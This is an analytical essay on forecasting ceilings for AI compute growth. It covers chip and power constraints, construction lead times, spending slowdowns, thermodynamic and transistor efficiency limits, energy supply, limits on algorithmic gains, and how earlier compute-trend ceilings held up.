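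Patel says in the interview that the phone and computer industries have no more capacity to give up, but he later predicts that falling phone sales will release more memory for AI. These claims could both be true if the easy transfers are over and further ones require prices high enough to make people stop buying phones. A forecaster could reasonably allow AI's share of EUV passes to rise to 50% by 2030, as Europe 2031 does for its conservative bound, but a share near 100% would mean almost no new phones or computers.

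The interviewer suggests that older factories might add 50 to 100 GW by reviving production of chips like those of 2020. Patel thinks this could happen if buyers became desperate, but warns that raw speed understates how much worse older chips are. On some models, Nvidia's Blackwell chips generate text about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, even though both use the same manufacturing process, because Blackwell chips exchange data much faster. A gigawatt of chips from older factories should therefore count for far less than a gigawatt of new chips.

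Developers can also use more electricity to get more computing from a limited supply of chips. Patel estimates that doubling the power through each square millimetre of chip, with more elaborate cooling, might yield 20% more output from the same wafers. This is worth doing when chips are the binding constraint and power is available, and it would raise the chip ceiling by 0.08 OOM. It would also double those chips' electricity demand, so a model that includes the gain in its chip ceiling has to include the extra demand in its power ceiling.

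## Allowing for limits on the speed of expansion

Turning money, electricity and chips into working data centres takes time, and the delay lowers the growth rate long before spending or computing capacity nears any maximum. A forecaster who extends today's growth rate up to a flat ceiling will therefore predict a slowdown that is too late and too sudden.

### The lead-time argument

In a 2025 newsletter article, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would soon slow even if nothing capped investment. Nobody knows how much revenue a thousandfold expansion would bring in, and it would cost at least a thousand times as much. Investors therefore expand by a smaller factor, perhaps tenfold, release the resulting models, look at the revenue and decide whether to expand again. Each expansion takes at least as long as the part that is slowest to build. Larger expansions include parts that take longer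 to build, so annual growth falls even if each expansion multiplies compute by the same factor.

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
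| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The figure for upgrading a factory includes 12 to 18 months for ASML to deliver the equipment, plus time to install it and bring production up to standard. For a new factory, Epoch AI starts from about three years of construction at TSMC's Arizona site and adds time for permits and other preparation.

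Epoch AI sums up the table as one extra year for every tenfold increase in compute. A straight line through the midpoints of the last five rows gives slightly more than a year, but the increases are uneven. Going from a $3 billion data centre to a $30 billion factory upgrade adds about six months, while the next tenfold increase, to a new factory, adds two and a half years. If the table is right, most of the delay comes after existing chip factories are full.

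### How the delays accumulate

The article's example is OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025. Epoch AI took the growth rate of 2.2 times a year from OpenAI's compute spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion a year later. At that rate, OpenAI's stock of compute would reach $1 trillion around 2030. If lead times lengthen, it would reach $1 trillion around 2035.

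A trillion dollars is only 1.8 OOMs above $15 billion, so it may seem odd that adding a year per OOM causes a five-year delay. The reason is that every later round is longer, not just the last one. Epoch AI describes the adjustment in words, but a simple formula gives the same dates. Suppose a round of investment takes c years at the start and a years longer for each OOM of growth. If the stock initially grows by g OOMs a year, then once it is x OOMs above its starting value

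growth rate = g × c ÷ (c + a·x)

time to reach x = x/g + a·x² ÷ (2·g·c)

The first term in the second line is the time the trend would take, and the second term is the delay. With g = 0.342, x = 1.82 and both c and a equal to one year, the trend takes 5.3 years and the delay is 4.9 years. Because the delay depends on the square of x, the first tenfold increase accounts for only 1.5 years of the delay.

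| Value of the stock | No added lead time | Half a year per tenfold | One year per tenfold | Yearly growth by then, in the one-year case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 | 1.68× |
| $150 billion | 2028 | 2029 | 2029 | 1.48× |
| $500 billion | 2029 | 2031 | 2033 | 1.37× |
| $1 trillion | 2030 | 2033 | 2035 | 1.32× |

Halving the added lead time halves the delay, to 2.4 years. The article is inconsistent about the size of the effect, with a headline estimate of one year per tenfold increase but a closing caveat that gives eight months and describes four as plausible. The trillion-dollar stock would arrive in early 2034 if the figure is eight months, or in mid-2032 if it is four.

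The length of the first round matters just as much. The formula reproduces 2035 only if the first round takes one year, but the table gives two to three years for projects of $10 billion to $30 billion. If the first round takes 2.5 years, an extra year is a smaller proportional change, so the delay shrinks to about two years.

If the trend is instead clipped at a flat ceiling of $1 trillion, the stock reaches $1 trillion in late 2030 and stays there. In the one-year case, the stock is worth only $215 billion at that point but is still growing by 44% a year. The flat-ceiling forecast is therefore nearly five times too high in late 2030 and too low after 2035, when the stock in the one-year case passes $1 trillion and keeps growing.

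Epoch AI applied the argument to a company's whole stock of compute. It expected developers to keep increasing the compute in their largest training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years, by giving those runs a larger share of the stock.

### Objections, and what companies have built since

Epoch AI raised several objections to its own argument. Investors might not need to wait for revenue if they could use benchmarks, or scaling laws for economic productivity, to predict what a larger model would earn. Builders can work faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically took about two years. Developers can also apply for permits before they have funding. A government in a hurry could spend heavily up front, and robots or AI systems might eventually speed up construction. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown, but acknowledged that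 there was little evidence on how much time extra spending can save.

Workers began clearing land for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the first of its eight buildings was running 16 months later, and the last two were probably running by November 2026, after 29 months. The site cost about $31 billion, so the table's two to three years was a good estimate for the whole project. But OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026 when only two buildings were running, reports that the company had already trained GPT-5.5 there. The relevant delay for the lead-time model is the time until investors learn something, which can be much shorter than the time to finish the site.

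Other sites are also ahead of the article's forecasts. Colossus 2 went from nothing in February 2025 to 280,000 H100-equivalents that October, and Epoch AI projected 1.1 million by July 2026. The 2025 article forecast Meta's Hyperion site for late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now projects 3.7 million H100-equivalents there by January 2028.

Epoch AI dates construction from land clearing or local permits, so these times leave out the months spent finding a site, arranging power and raising money. A model of the time between deciding to build a data center and using it should add those months. Some projects are also going slowly. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* compares OpenAI's sites unfavourably with its competitors' and describes unexpected trouble with the power plants OpenAI is building for them.

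Contracted capacity far exceeds what has been built. By April 2026 OpenAI had secured 10 GW in the United States, a target it had set for 2029, and had added more than 3 GW of that in 90 days. Only 0.3 GW of Stargate was running at the time. In August OpenAI leased a campus reported as 10 GW in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) and as 8 GW in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026). Lilly reports that Nvidia's guarantee covers a first phase of 4.25 GW. This fits the lead-time argument, which implies that investors will back one phase at a time, although this phase is about five times the size of Abilene.

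So far OpenAI has grown faster than the example's trend, even with no lead time added. Epoch AI estimates that it was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At Abilene's cost of about $31,000 each, they would be worth $53 billion, a value the 2.2-fold trend reaches in early 2027. Some of the gap probably comes from a starting estimate that was too low. But OpenAI's compute spending has been tripling each year. If the formula starts from $53 billion at the beginning of 2026 and uses threefold growth, the stock reaches $1 trillion in 2030, even with a full year added per tenfold increase. Updating the inputs moved the date by about five years, as much as the lead-time effect did in the original example.

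OpenAI's plans nevertheless imply a slowdown. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a July presentation that puts compute and infrastructure spending at $856 billion from 2026 to 2030. If spending starts at $50 billion in 2026 and grows at a steady rate, it must grow about 65% a year to reach that total. The lead-time formula, with the original inputs and a year per tenfold increase, gives 59% a year from mid-2026 to mid-2030. The match may be a coincidence. A company's plans also reflect what it can afford, and this plan has already grown from the roughly $600 billion OpenAI announced in February. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that growth matching an OpenAI compute projection would delay some AI capabilities by years.

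Renting helps explain why OpenAI has not slowed yet. It owns very little of its hardware and used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so it can grow by taking a larger share of what others have built. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. After that, industry-wide lead times would limit them directly, so a forecaster should apply the lead-time model to the world's stock of compute and model a single developer's share separately.

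### When spending stops outgrowing the economy

Growth can also fall sharply because one of its causes runs out. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) compared the system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the one then planned for Abilene in 2026. Computing speed rises about 160-fold over those four years, or 3.55-fold a year. Price-performance improves about 1.4-fold a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest.

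Nesov estimated that the Abilene system would cost $22 billion to $28 billion, and that the cost of such systems was growing 2.35-fold a year. On that trend, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought would probably not happen unless AI had become far more capable by then. If spending stops rising, computing power grows only as fast as price-performance improves, and its growth slows from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year.

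Growth of 3.55 times a year multiplies computing speed by 2,000 between 2022 and 2028. If growth then slows to 1.4 times a year, the next factor of 2,000 takes until about 2050. That date depends heavily on the growth rate after 2028.

| Growth after 2028 | Assumption | Second 2,000-fold gain complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1.21× | Price-performance improves more slowly | 2068 |
| 1.40× | Spending is constant after inflation | 2050 |
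| 1.44× | Spending grows 3% a year, with the economy | 2048 |
| 1.55× | Spending grows 10% a year | 2045 |

The 1.55 comes from Nesov's discussion with a commenter, who reached about the same rate from the supply side by assuming that chip production grows 1.3-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.2-fold. Nesov also estimated that if chip designers gave up their profit margins, the cost of a system could fall by at most 60%. That would be a one-time gain of 2.8 years and would leave the growth rate unchanged.

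The lowest rate, a 1.21-times yearly improvement in computing per dollar, comes from comparing Nesov's figures with the finished site. Abilene's computing speed is within about 10% of what he expected, but it cost $31 billion. That is about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with his $45,000 for systems built in 2024. The two cost estimates may not cover the same things. Another commenter pointed out that slower spending could slow hardware progress, because chip designers would have less to spend on research.

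The slowdown begins when investors stop increasing AI's share of the economy, which Nesov guesses will happen in 2028. According to Fitzgerald, spending by the four largest cloud companies rose 22% in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that would more than double it in a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. A forecaster can use a probability distribution for the date of the slowdown instead of fixing it at 2028.

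### A declining growth rate

When a forecaster expects growth to fade but can't name the cause or the date, a declining growth rate is the simplest choice:

growth rate at time t = g∞ + (g₀ − g∞) × e^(−δt)

Here g₀ is the current growth rate in natural logarithms, g∞ is the rate it eventually settles at, and δ sets how fast the difference fades. The difference halves every 0.69/δ years. Adding up the growth gives the level:

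ln x(t) = ln x₀ + g∞·t + (g₀ − g∞) × (1 − e^(−δt)) ÷ δ

Setting the long-run growth rate g∞ to zero implies a ceiling of x₀ × e^(g₀/δ). If g∞ equals the economy's growth rate, spending settles at a constant share of output. For training compute, the natural choice for g∞ is the economy's growth rate plus the rate at which price-performance improves.

Estimating δ from recent data is risky. TrendForce, as reported by Telecompaper, expects capital expenditure at nine cloud companies to grow 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027, which means that logarithmic growth falls by 35%. If it kept falling by 35% a year, spending would grow 36% in 2028 and 22% in 2029, and eventually level off at $3.7 trillion. TrendForce's earlier forecast for 2027 was 50%, which implies a ceiling of $2.4 trillion if 2026 spending is the same, so adding ten percentage points to one year's forecast raises the ceiling by about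 half.

### Adjustment costs

A model that calculates how much investment would be profitable needs something else to prevent an immediate jump to trillions of dollars. Economists often use an adjustment cost, an extra expense that rises with the speed of expansion. In the usual quadratic form, adding equipment worth I to a stock worth K costs

total cost = I + (φ/2) × I²/K

where φ measures how expensive haste is. A company expands until the last dollar of equipment costs as much as it is worth. If each dollar of equipment is worth q dollars to the company, this gives

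I/K = (q − 1) ÷ φ

Suppose φ is 0.5. A company that values a dollar of equipment at $1.10 adds 20% to its stock in a year, before allowing for wear. At $1.50 it doubles the stock, and at $2 it triples it. Expanding the stock from $15 billion to $1 trillion in a single year would cost about $17 trillion. Reaching the same size by multiplying the stock by 2.2 each year would cost about $1.3 trillion in total. Any size is possible, but reaching it quickly may not be worth the money.

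The parameter φ is hard to measure. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's existing data-centre capacity, possibly at a large premium. Both suggest that computing capacity costs more when a company needs it immediately, but the prices also reflect higher demand for AI. Under the quadratic form, a company can also buy any speed it can pay for, which is unrealistic, as Microsoft's late deliveries showed. A forecast for the next year or two should rely on sites already under construction.

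### Choosing between a speed limit and a fixed maximum

A fixed maximum suits a limit that time won't remove, such as the fact that spending can't exceed what the world produces. The lead-time formula is better for roughly the next decade of construction, when larger projects are possible but take longer. For forecasts that run to 2040 or 2050, the growth rate that remains after spending levels off usually matters more than the exact level at which it does so, and the forecaster should state that rate. Adjustment costs belong in models such as *GATE* that set investment according to its returns.

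Lists of projects under construction can make a slowdown look stronger than it is. The record for computing capacity at a single site has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's projections imply growth of only 2.2-fold a year from Colossus 2 in July 2026 to Hyperion in January 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects a larger site, with 5.1 million H100-equivalents, for the last quarter of 2028, which would bring the average since July 2026 down to about 1.9-fold a year. But a list of projects under construction in 2026 would leave out any site started in 2027, and a site that takes 16 months to build could start that year and open before New Mexico is finished.

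A model can combine a speed limit with a ceiling by first calculating growth under the speed limit and then capping the result. The two limits should represent different obstacles. If the forecaster has already slowed growth because new chip factories take four or five years, a chip ceiling based on the same factory schedule would count that delay twice.

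## Finding the physical limits of computing efficiency

Physics limits how much computation a joule of energy (one watt for one second) can power. Thermodynamics sets a limit far above current efficiency for any computer that discards information. The transistors in today's chips will probably stop improving long before that, at roughly 200 times current efficiency. Most forecasts need a ceiling on FLOP per dollar, which forecasters can calculate from either limit and an electricity price.

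### Landauer's limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy that erasing a bit can cost. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Resetting the bit to 0 leaves only one possible state, so the bit loses that entropy. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least as much. At temperature T, that means absorbing heat of at least

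energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment that came close to this limit by erasing a bit with a tiny particle held in place by laser light. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that reaching the limit exactly would take forever, because the system would have to stay in equilibrium throughout, and that faster computation uses more energy.

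The forecaster then has to convert erasures into FLOP. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, does this by assuming that each operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one. That loses 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. With its rounded figure of 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, the limit is

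3 × 10²⁰ ÷ 10 = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule

Forethought puts today's chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so the gap is about 3 million-fold, or 6.5 OOMs.

Only the formula for the energy per erasure is physics. The other inputs are assumptions, and some of them matter a great deal.

| Assumption | Value used | Alternative | Effect on the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | about 300 K | 373 K, a very hot chip | −0.1 OOM |
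| Precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | +0.3 OOM |
| Erasures per operation | 10 | about 100, if every logic gate discards its inputs | −1 OOM |
| Reversible computing | none | used throughout | no fixed limit |

Cooling the chip doesn't save energy overall on Earth. A colder chip uses less energy for each erasure, but even an ideal refrigerator uses as much energy as the cooling saves.

The starting value is also debatable, because 10¹³ is a peak rate for the chip alone. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) uses 10¹² to allow for moving data, cooling and time when chips run below full speed. That would widen the gap to 7.5 OOMs, although better software and data-centre design could close some of it without better chips.

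### Why erasures per operation are not fixed

D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, apply Landauer's principle to a whole computation instead of charging for each operation:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2 × (bits of entropy in the input − bits of entropy in the output)

The entropy of a stored number is usually a little less than its length in bits. D'Ambrosia and colleagues show that a normally distributed value has about p + 2.46 bits of entropy, where p is the number of significant binary digits. For a common 8-bit format, that is about 6.5 bits, so Forethought's figure of 8 bits is slightly high.

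Counting the bits erased over the whole computation makes a much bigger difference. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows, the main kind of work in AI training, takes about 2n³ operations. The input is 2n² numbers and the output is n², so with 8-bit numbers the computation has to erase about 8n² bits, or 4/n bits per operation. For n = 10,000 that is 0.0004 bits instead of 10, which raises the limit 25,000-fold. An ordinary chip couldn't approach this higher limit, because it discards intermediate results at every step. Forethought's figure of 10 erasures per operation therefore applies to one way of building computers, and a different design could need far fewer.

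A reversible computing operation keeps enough information to recover its inputs, so it erases nothing and Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for it. According to *Information Physics of Intelligence*, Charles Bennett showed that such operations can use arbitrarily little energy, given more time and memory. But Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, point out that blank memory is a thermodynamic resource, so a computer may seem to beat the limit only because its energy count omits the energy needed to prepare that memory.

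Engineers have built small circuits of this type. *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* (2026) cites a superconducting 8-bit adder that used 24 kT per junction, about 35 times kT ln 2. Superconducting circuits work only at very low temperatures, so a fair comparison with ordinary chips must include the energy used to cool them.

Analogue machines might also avoid Landauer's limit. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks*, argues that the limit applies to memory with several long-lived states, not to computation as such. He calculates that an ideal physical network could run a trained model using about five orders of magnitude less energy than the Landauer benchmark for a 16-bit digital chip. His calculation leaves out the energy a real machine would need to convert data, correct errors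 and store the model's parameters.

### The limit for present transistors

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how far the technology in nearly all of today's processors could go. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = Q × N₁ + C × L × N₂ × V²

| Input | Range | Basis |
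|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Landauer's limit, raised so that switches work reliably |
| N₁, transistors switched | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier, with or without control circuits |
| N₂, wires charged | 30 to 3,000 | At least one per transistor |
| C, capacitance of a metre of wire | 20 to 200 picofarads | Today's value or up to ten times better |
| L, length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | About five times the spacing of transistors |
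| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Slightly to far below today's 0.7 |

Ho and colleagues draw each input from a log-uniform distribution and allow for possible correlations between some inputs. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude.

At 4-bit precision, with five erasures per operation, this efficiency is about 15,000 times lower than Landauer's limit allows. Switching a transistor reliably takes 60 times the energy of one erasure, using the middle value, and an operation switches 300 transistors instead of erasing 5 bits, which adds another factor of 60. The energy for the wires and the spread of the inputs account for the remaining factor of four.

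To compare the result with the H100, Ho and colleagues convert it to 16-bit operations. They assume that energy rises with the square of precision, so they divide by 16 and get 2.9 × 10¹⁴. The H100 reaches 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. Without the conversion, the figure would be more than 3,000-fold, and if energy rose only in proportion to precision, it would be about 840-fold.

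With a lognormal distribution, the standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude gives an 80% interval from 26-fold to about 1,600-fold. Even this interval may be optimistic, because the model uses the lengths of wires inside the arithmetic unit, and reading a single bit from memory now takes about 5 picojoules, more than 30 times the energy of a 16-bit operation. The estimate excludes reversible, analogue and optical computing, and designs that compute inside memory. It is a ceiling on one technology, so a forecaster who uses it for 2060 assumes that nothing replaces that technology.

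The paper's printed range for the wires, 1.5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, was mistakenly calculated with the voltage instead of the voltage squared. Squaring the voltage, as the formula requires, makes the upper end ten times higher. Recalculating the overall mean with the correct formula and independent inputs gives about 5 × 10¹⁵, close to the published value, so the error probably affects only the printed range.

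### How many years away the limits are

Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency depend on which chips they cover. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that efficiency doubled every 3.0 years for graphics chips used in machine learning and every 2.7 years for graphics chips in general, which are gains of 26% and 29% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers only leading AI chips and gives 40%. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives both the 40% figure and a doubling time of 2.7 years, but efficiency growing 40% a year doubles in just over two years.

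| Yearly gain | Years to the transistor limit (200-fold) | Years to Landauer's limit (3 million-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.26× | 23 | 64 |
| 1.28× | 21 | 60 |
| 1.40× | 16 | 44 |

The two columns start from different years. The 200-fold gain is measured from the H100, which came out in 2022. If efficiency grows 1.28 times a year, transistors reach their limit in about 2043, with an 80% interval of 13 to 30 years after the H100. The 3 million-fold gain is measured from chips of about 2025 and would be reached in about 2085.

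These dates assume that progress continues at full speed until it stops. Under *GATE*'s logarithmic rule, which slows growth as the remaining gap shrinks, 21 years would bring only a 28-fold gain. The trend may also be uneven. Sharma notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are not clearly more efficient at peak speed than the Blackwell chips before them, because they draw about twice the power. Rubin's gains come from faster memory and better connections between chips.

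Developers can no longer count on lower precision for much more efficiency. According to Epoch AI, common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can shrink little further, if at all.

### From joules to dollars

A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules, so at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour a dollar buys 72 million joules. Multiplying that by FLOP per joule gives the most computation a dollar could buy if electricity were the only cost.

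| | FLOP per joule | FLOP per dollar of electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Today's chips, 8-bit peak | 10¹³ | 7 × 10²⁰ |
| Transistor limit, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10²² |
| Transistor limit, 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | about 10²³ |
| Transistor limit, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10²³ |
| Cotra's hardware ceiling | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 10²⁴ |
| Landauer's limit, 8-bit | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10²⁷ |

Cotra's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar is about 12 times the 8-bit transistor limit and 1/2,000 of Landauer's limit. Thermodynamics therefore permits her number, but it also permits one a thousand times higher, so her choice of ceiling is a judgment about technology. If the transistor estimate is lognormal, present technology has about a 6% chance of being able to reach her ceiling with 8-bit operations and a 25% chance with 4-bit operations, even if the chips were free. Someone who adopts 10²⁴ is probably betting on a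 new kind of hardware or on electricity at about 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour.

The cost of computing also includes chips. Ho and colleagues calculate that running a $30,000 H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If electricity stayed near a tenth of the total cost, the 8-bit transistor limit would allow about 10²² FLOP per dollar at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

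Trends in price-performance and energy efficiency can also contradict each other well before either reaches its limit, because electricity is part of the cost of computing. If price-performance keeps growing at Epoch AI's rate of 1.49 times a year and energy efficiency at only 1.28 times, electricity's share of the cost of each operation would rise by 16% a year. Starting from the H100's figures, electricity would make up the entire cost in about 16 years. After that, FLOP per dollar could grow no faster than FLOP per joule unless electricity became cheaper. The contradiction may come from combining rates measured over different periods, since Epoch AI also finds that energy efficiency and cost-effectiveness have improved at roughly the same rate.

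### The total supply of energy

Physical limits on efficiency cap the computation from each joule, but developers can also use more energy. Forethought estimates that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity in early 2025, and that this share could rise 100-fold. It estimates that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available for AI chips by 300,000, which Forethought counts as about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output in space would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

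These figures roughly agree with Sharma's, who puts the world's energy use at 2 × 10¹³ watts and the sun's output at 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Multiplying current energy use by 3,000 gives 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, about a third of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The first factor already needs updating, because if the 30 gigawatts of AI data centres at the end of 2025 ran at half capacity, they would use about 0.4% of the world's electricity, and a rise to 30% would be about 70-fold.

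Typical forecasts stay far below this ceiling. With 10¹⁶ watts and chips at the 8-bit transistor limit, the world could perform about 4 × 10³⁸ FLOP a year, more than six orders of magnitude above the central requirement of 10³² FLOP used earlier.

### A scenario that nears the limit by 2035

Sharma adapts a scale that ranks civilisations by the power they can use, and asks how much computation each level could support. His three scenarios for the largest training run all start from 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. In the fastest, training compute grows tenfold a year and reaches 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP in 2035, a billionfold increase. He allows the energy used by the run to grow 100- to 1,000-fold, so efficiency has to improve by a factor of one million to ten million, from 10¹² FLOP per joule to between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹.

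The arithmetic is right, and Sharma correctly describes the scenario as a stress test, not a prediction. But he goes too far in writing that the scenario approaches or exceeds the thermodynamic limit under any reasonable assumption about bits per operation. With Forethought's figure of 10 bit erasures per operation, it stays 3 to 30 times below the limit. It would exceed the limit only if each operation erased more than 35 to 350 bits.

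The transistor limit is a much bigger obstacle. The scenario requires 850 to 8,500 times the efficiency that 8-bit operations could reach with present technology. Efficiency would have to grow by a factor of 4.6 to 6 each year, but at a factor of 1.28 a year it would improve only about ninefold by 2035.

A chart elsewhere in the paper gives this scenario an efficiency of only 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule in 2035. At that efficiency, the run would use 3 × 10²⁰ joules, about half the energy the world used in 2024. The two parts of the paper therefore use the same name for different scenarios.

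Sharma's slowest scenario also requires efficiency to improve faster than any of the measured rates. Training compute grows about 3.5-fold a year in this scenario. With the same allowance for energy, efficiency has to improve 80- to 800-fold in nine years, or 1.6- to 2.1-fold a year.

The same method gives a more useful check on today's trend. If training compute grows fivefold a year from Sharma's starting point and efficiency grows 1.28-fold a year, the largest run of 2035 would use about a tenth of the world's current yearly energy, but its chips would still be far from either efficiency limit. A forecast that extends rapid growth into the 2030s would therefore reach the limits of energy supply well before the physical limits of computation.

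### Limits on algorithmic gain

Forethought suggests that better software could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs). It starts from an estimate that a person's lifetime learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Writing before GPT-6 existed, Forethought assumed that OpenAI would train it with 10²⁹ FLOP and that each of its computations would be as useful as one in a human brain. The brain would then learn 5 OOMs more efficiently than GPT-6. Forethought adds 4 to 10 OOMs for improvements beyond the brain, which gives a range of 9 to 15, and takes the middle.

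Both numbers behind the first 5 OOMs are uncertain. A lifetime total of 10²⁴ FLOP assumes the brain runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 30 years, but Sharma reports estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. At the high end, a lifetime of learning takes 10²⁶ FLOP, and the gap shrinks to 3 OOMs. The training run needed to match human learning could also be smaller. If it took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest run by mid-2026, the gap would be 2.7 OOMs with the low estimate for the brain and 0.7 with the high one.

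The remaining 4 to 10 OOMs are harder to check. There are good reasons to think software could learn more efficiently than a brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution had to work within biological constraints. But none of these reasons is quantified. The range comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, who say they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". In a comment on the paper, Davidson says he asked various people how large the gains might be and then had others review the results. He calls the estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that they deserve a much wider range.

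For hardware, a physical law sets the least energy needed to erase a bit, and engineers can measure how far a chip is from that limit. Nobody has a comparable law for the least computation needed to learn a skill. The brain shows that its own level of efficiency is possible, but it's unclear whether anyone can work out what that level is. Forecasters can only make informed guesses about how far software could go beyond it. Yet software accounts for more than half of the 23 orders of magnitude that Forethought gets by adding the limits for software, chips and energy on Earth.

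Forecasters using this estimate should extend its lower end to about 5 OOMs, the sum of the smallest gap to the brain and the smallest gain beyond it. If algorithms kept improving by 0.4 OOM a year, they would reach a ceiling of 5 to 15 OOMs between 12 and 38 years after the starting date.

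## How earlier ceilings have fared

Forecasters have set ceilings on computing trends for decades, and some of the dates they gave have now passed. A ceiling fails as soon as the quantity exceeds it, but it can't be judged a success until the trend would otherwise have reached it. For example, no training run has cost more than Cotra's ceiling of 1% of US GDP, but this isn't evidence for the ceiling because, by the best estimates, the most expensive run cost about 1/700 of that amount.

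### A trend that did break

In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Musser (2022) tested a trend that OpenAI had identified in 2018. The compute used to train the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or about 11.5-fold growth a year. They priced the trend at Google's rental rates and calculated when a single model would cost as much as various large undertakings.

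| What one model would cost as much as | Date on the trend |
|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| A year of Apollo, at 2.2% of GDP ($450 billion) | October 2024 |
| All of US GDP | June 2026 |

The Apollo figure is more than five times the Congressional Research Service's 0.4%, but at this growth rate, using the lower figure moves the date by only about eight months. Even if cheaper chips doubled compute per dollar every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP in May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have broken.

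Lohn and Musser described two other limits, chip supply and engineering. They estimated that data centres received about 35 million AI chips a year, and calculated that by December 2025 a single model would need every chip in every data centre for three years. A tenfold error in the chip estimate would move that date by only a year. The engineering problem was making many chips work together. Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest models of 2021, had needed 4,480 chips, and the traffic between chips grows with the size of the model. Lohn and Musser thought this was arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and some experts they cited doubted that developers could split the work much further.

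The trend did break. Extrapolating it gave about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2021, but the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10²⁶ was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, about three years behind the trend. Grok 4 followed that July with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the extrapolated figure for that date.

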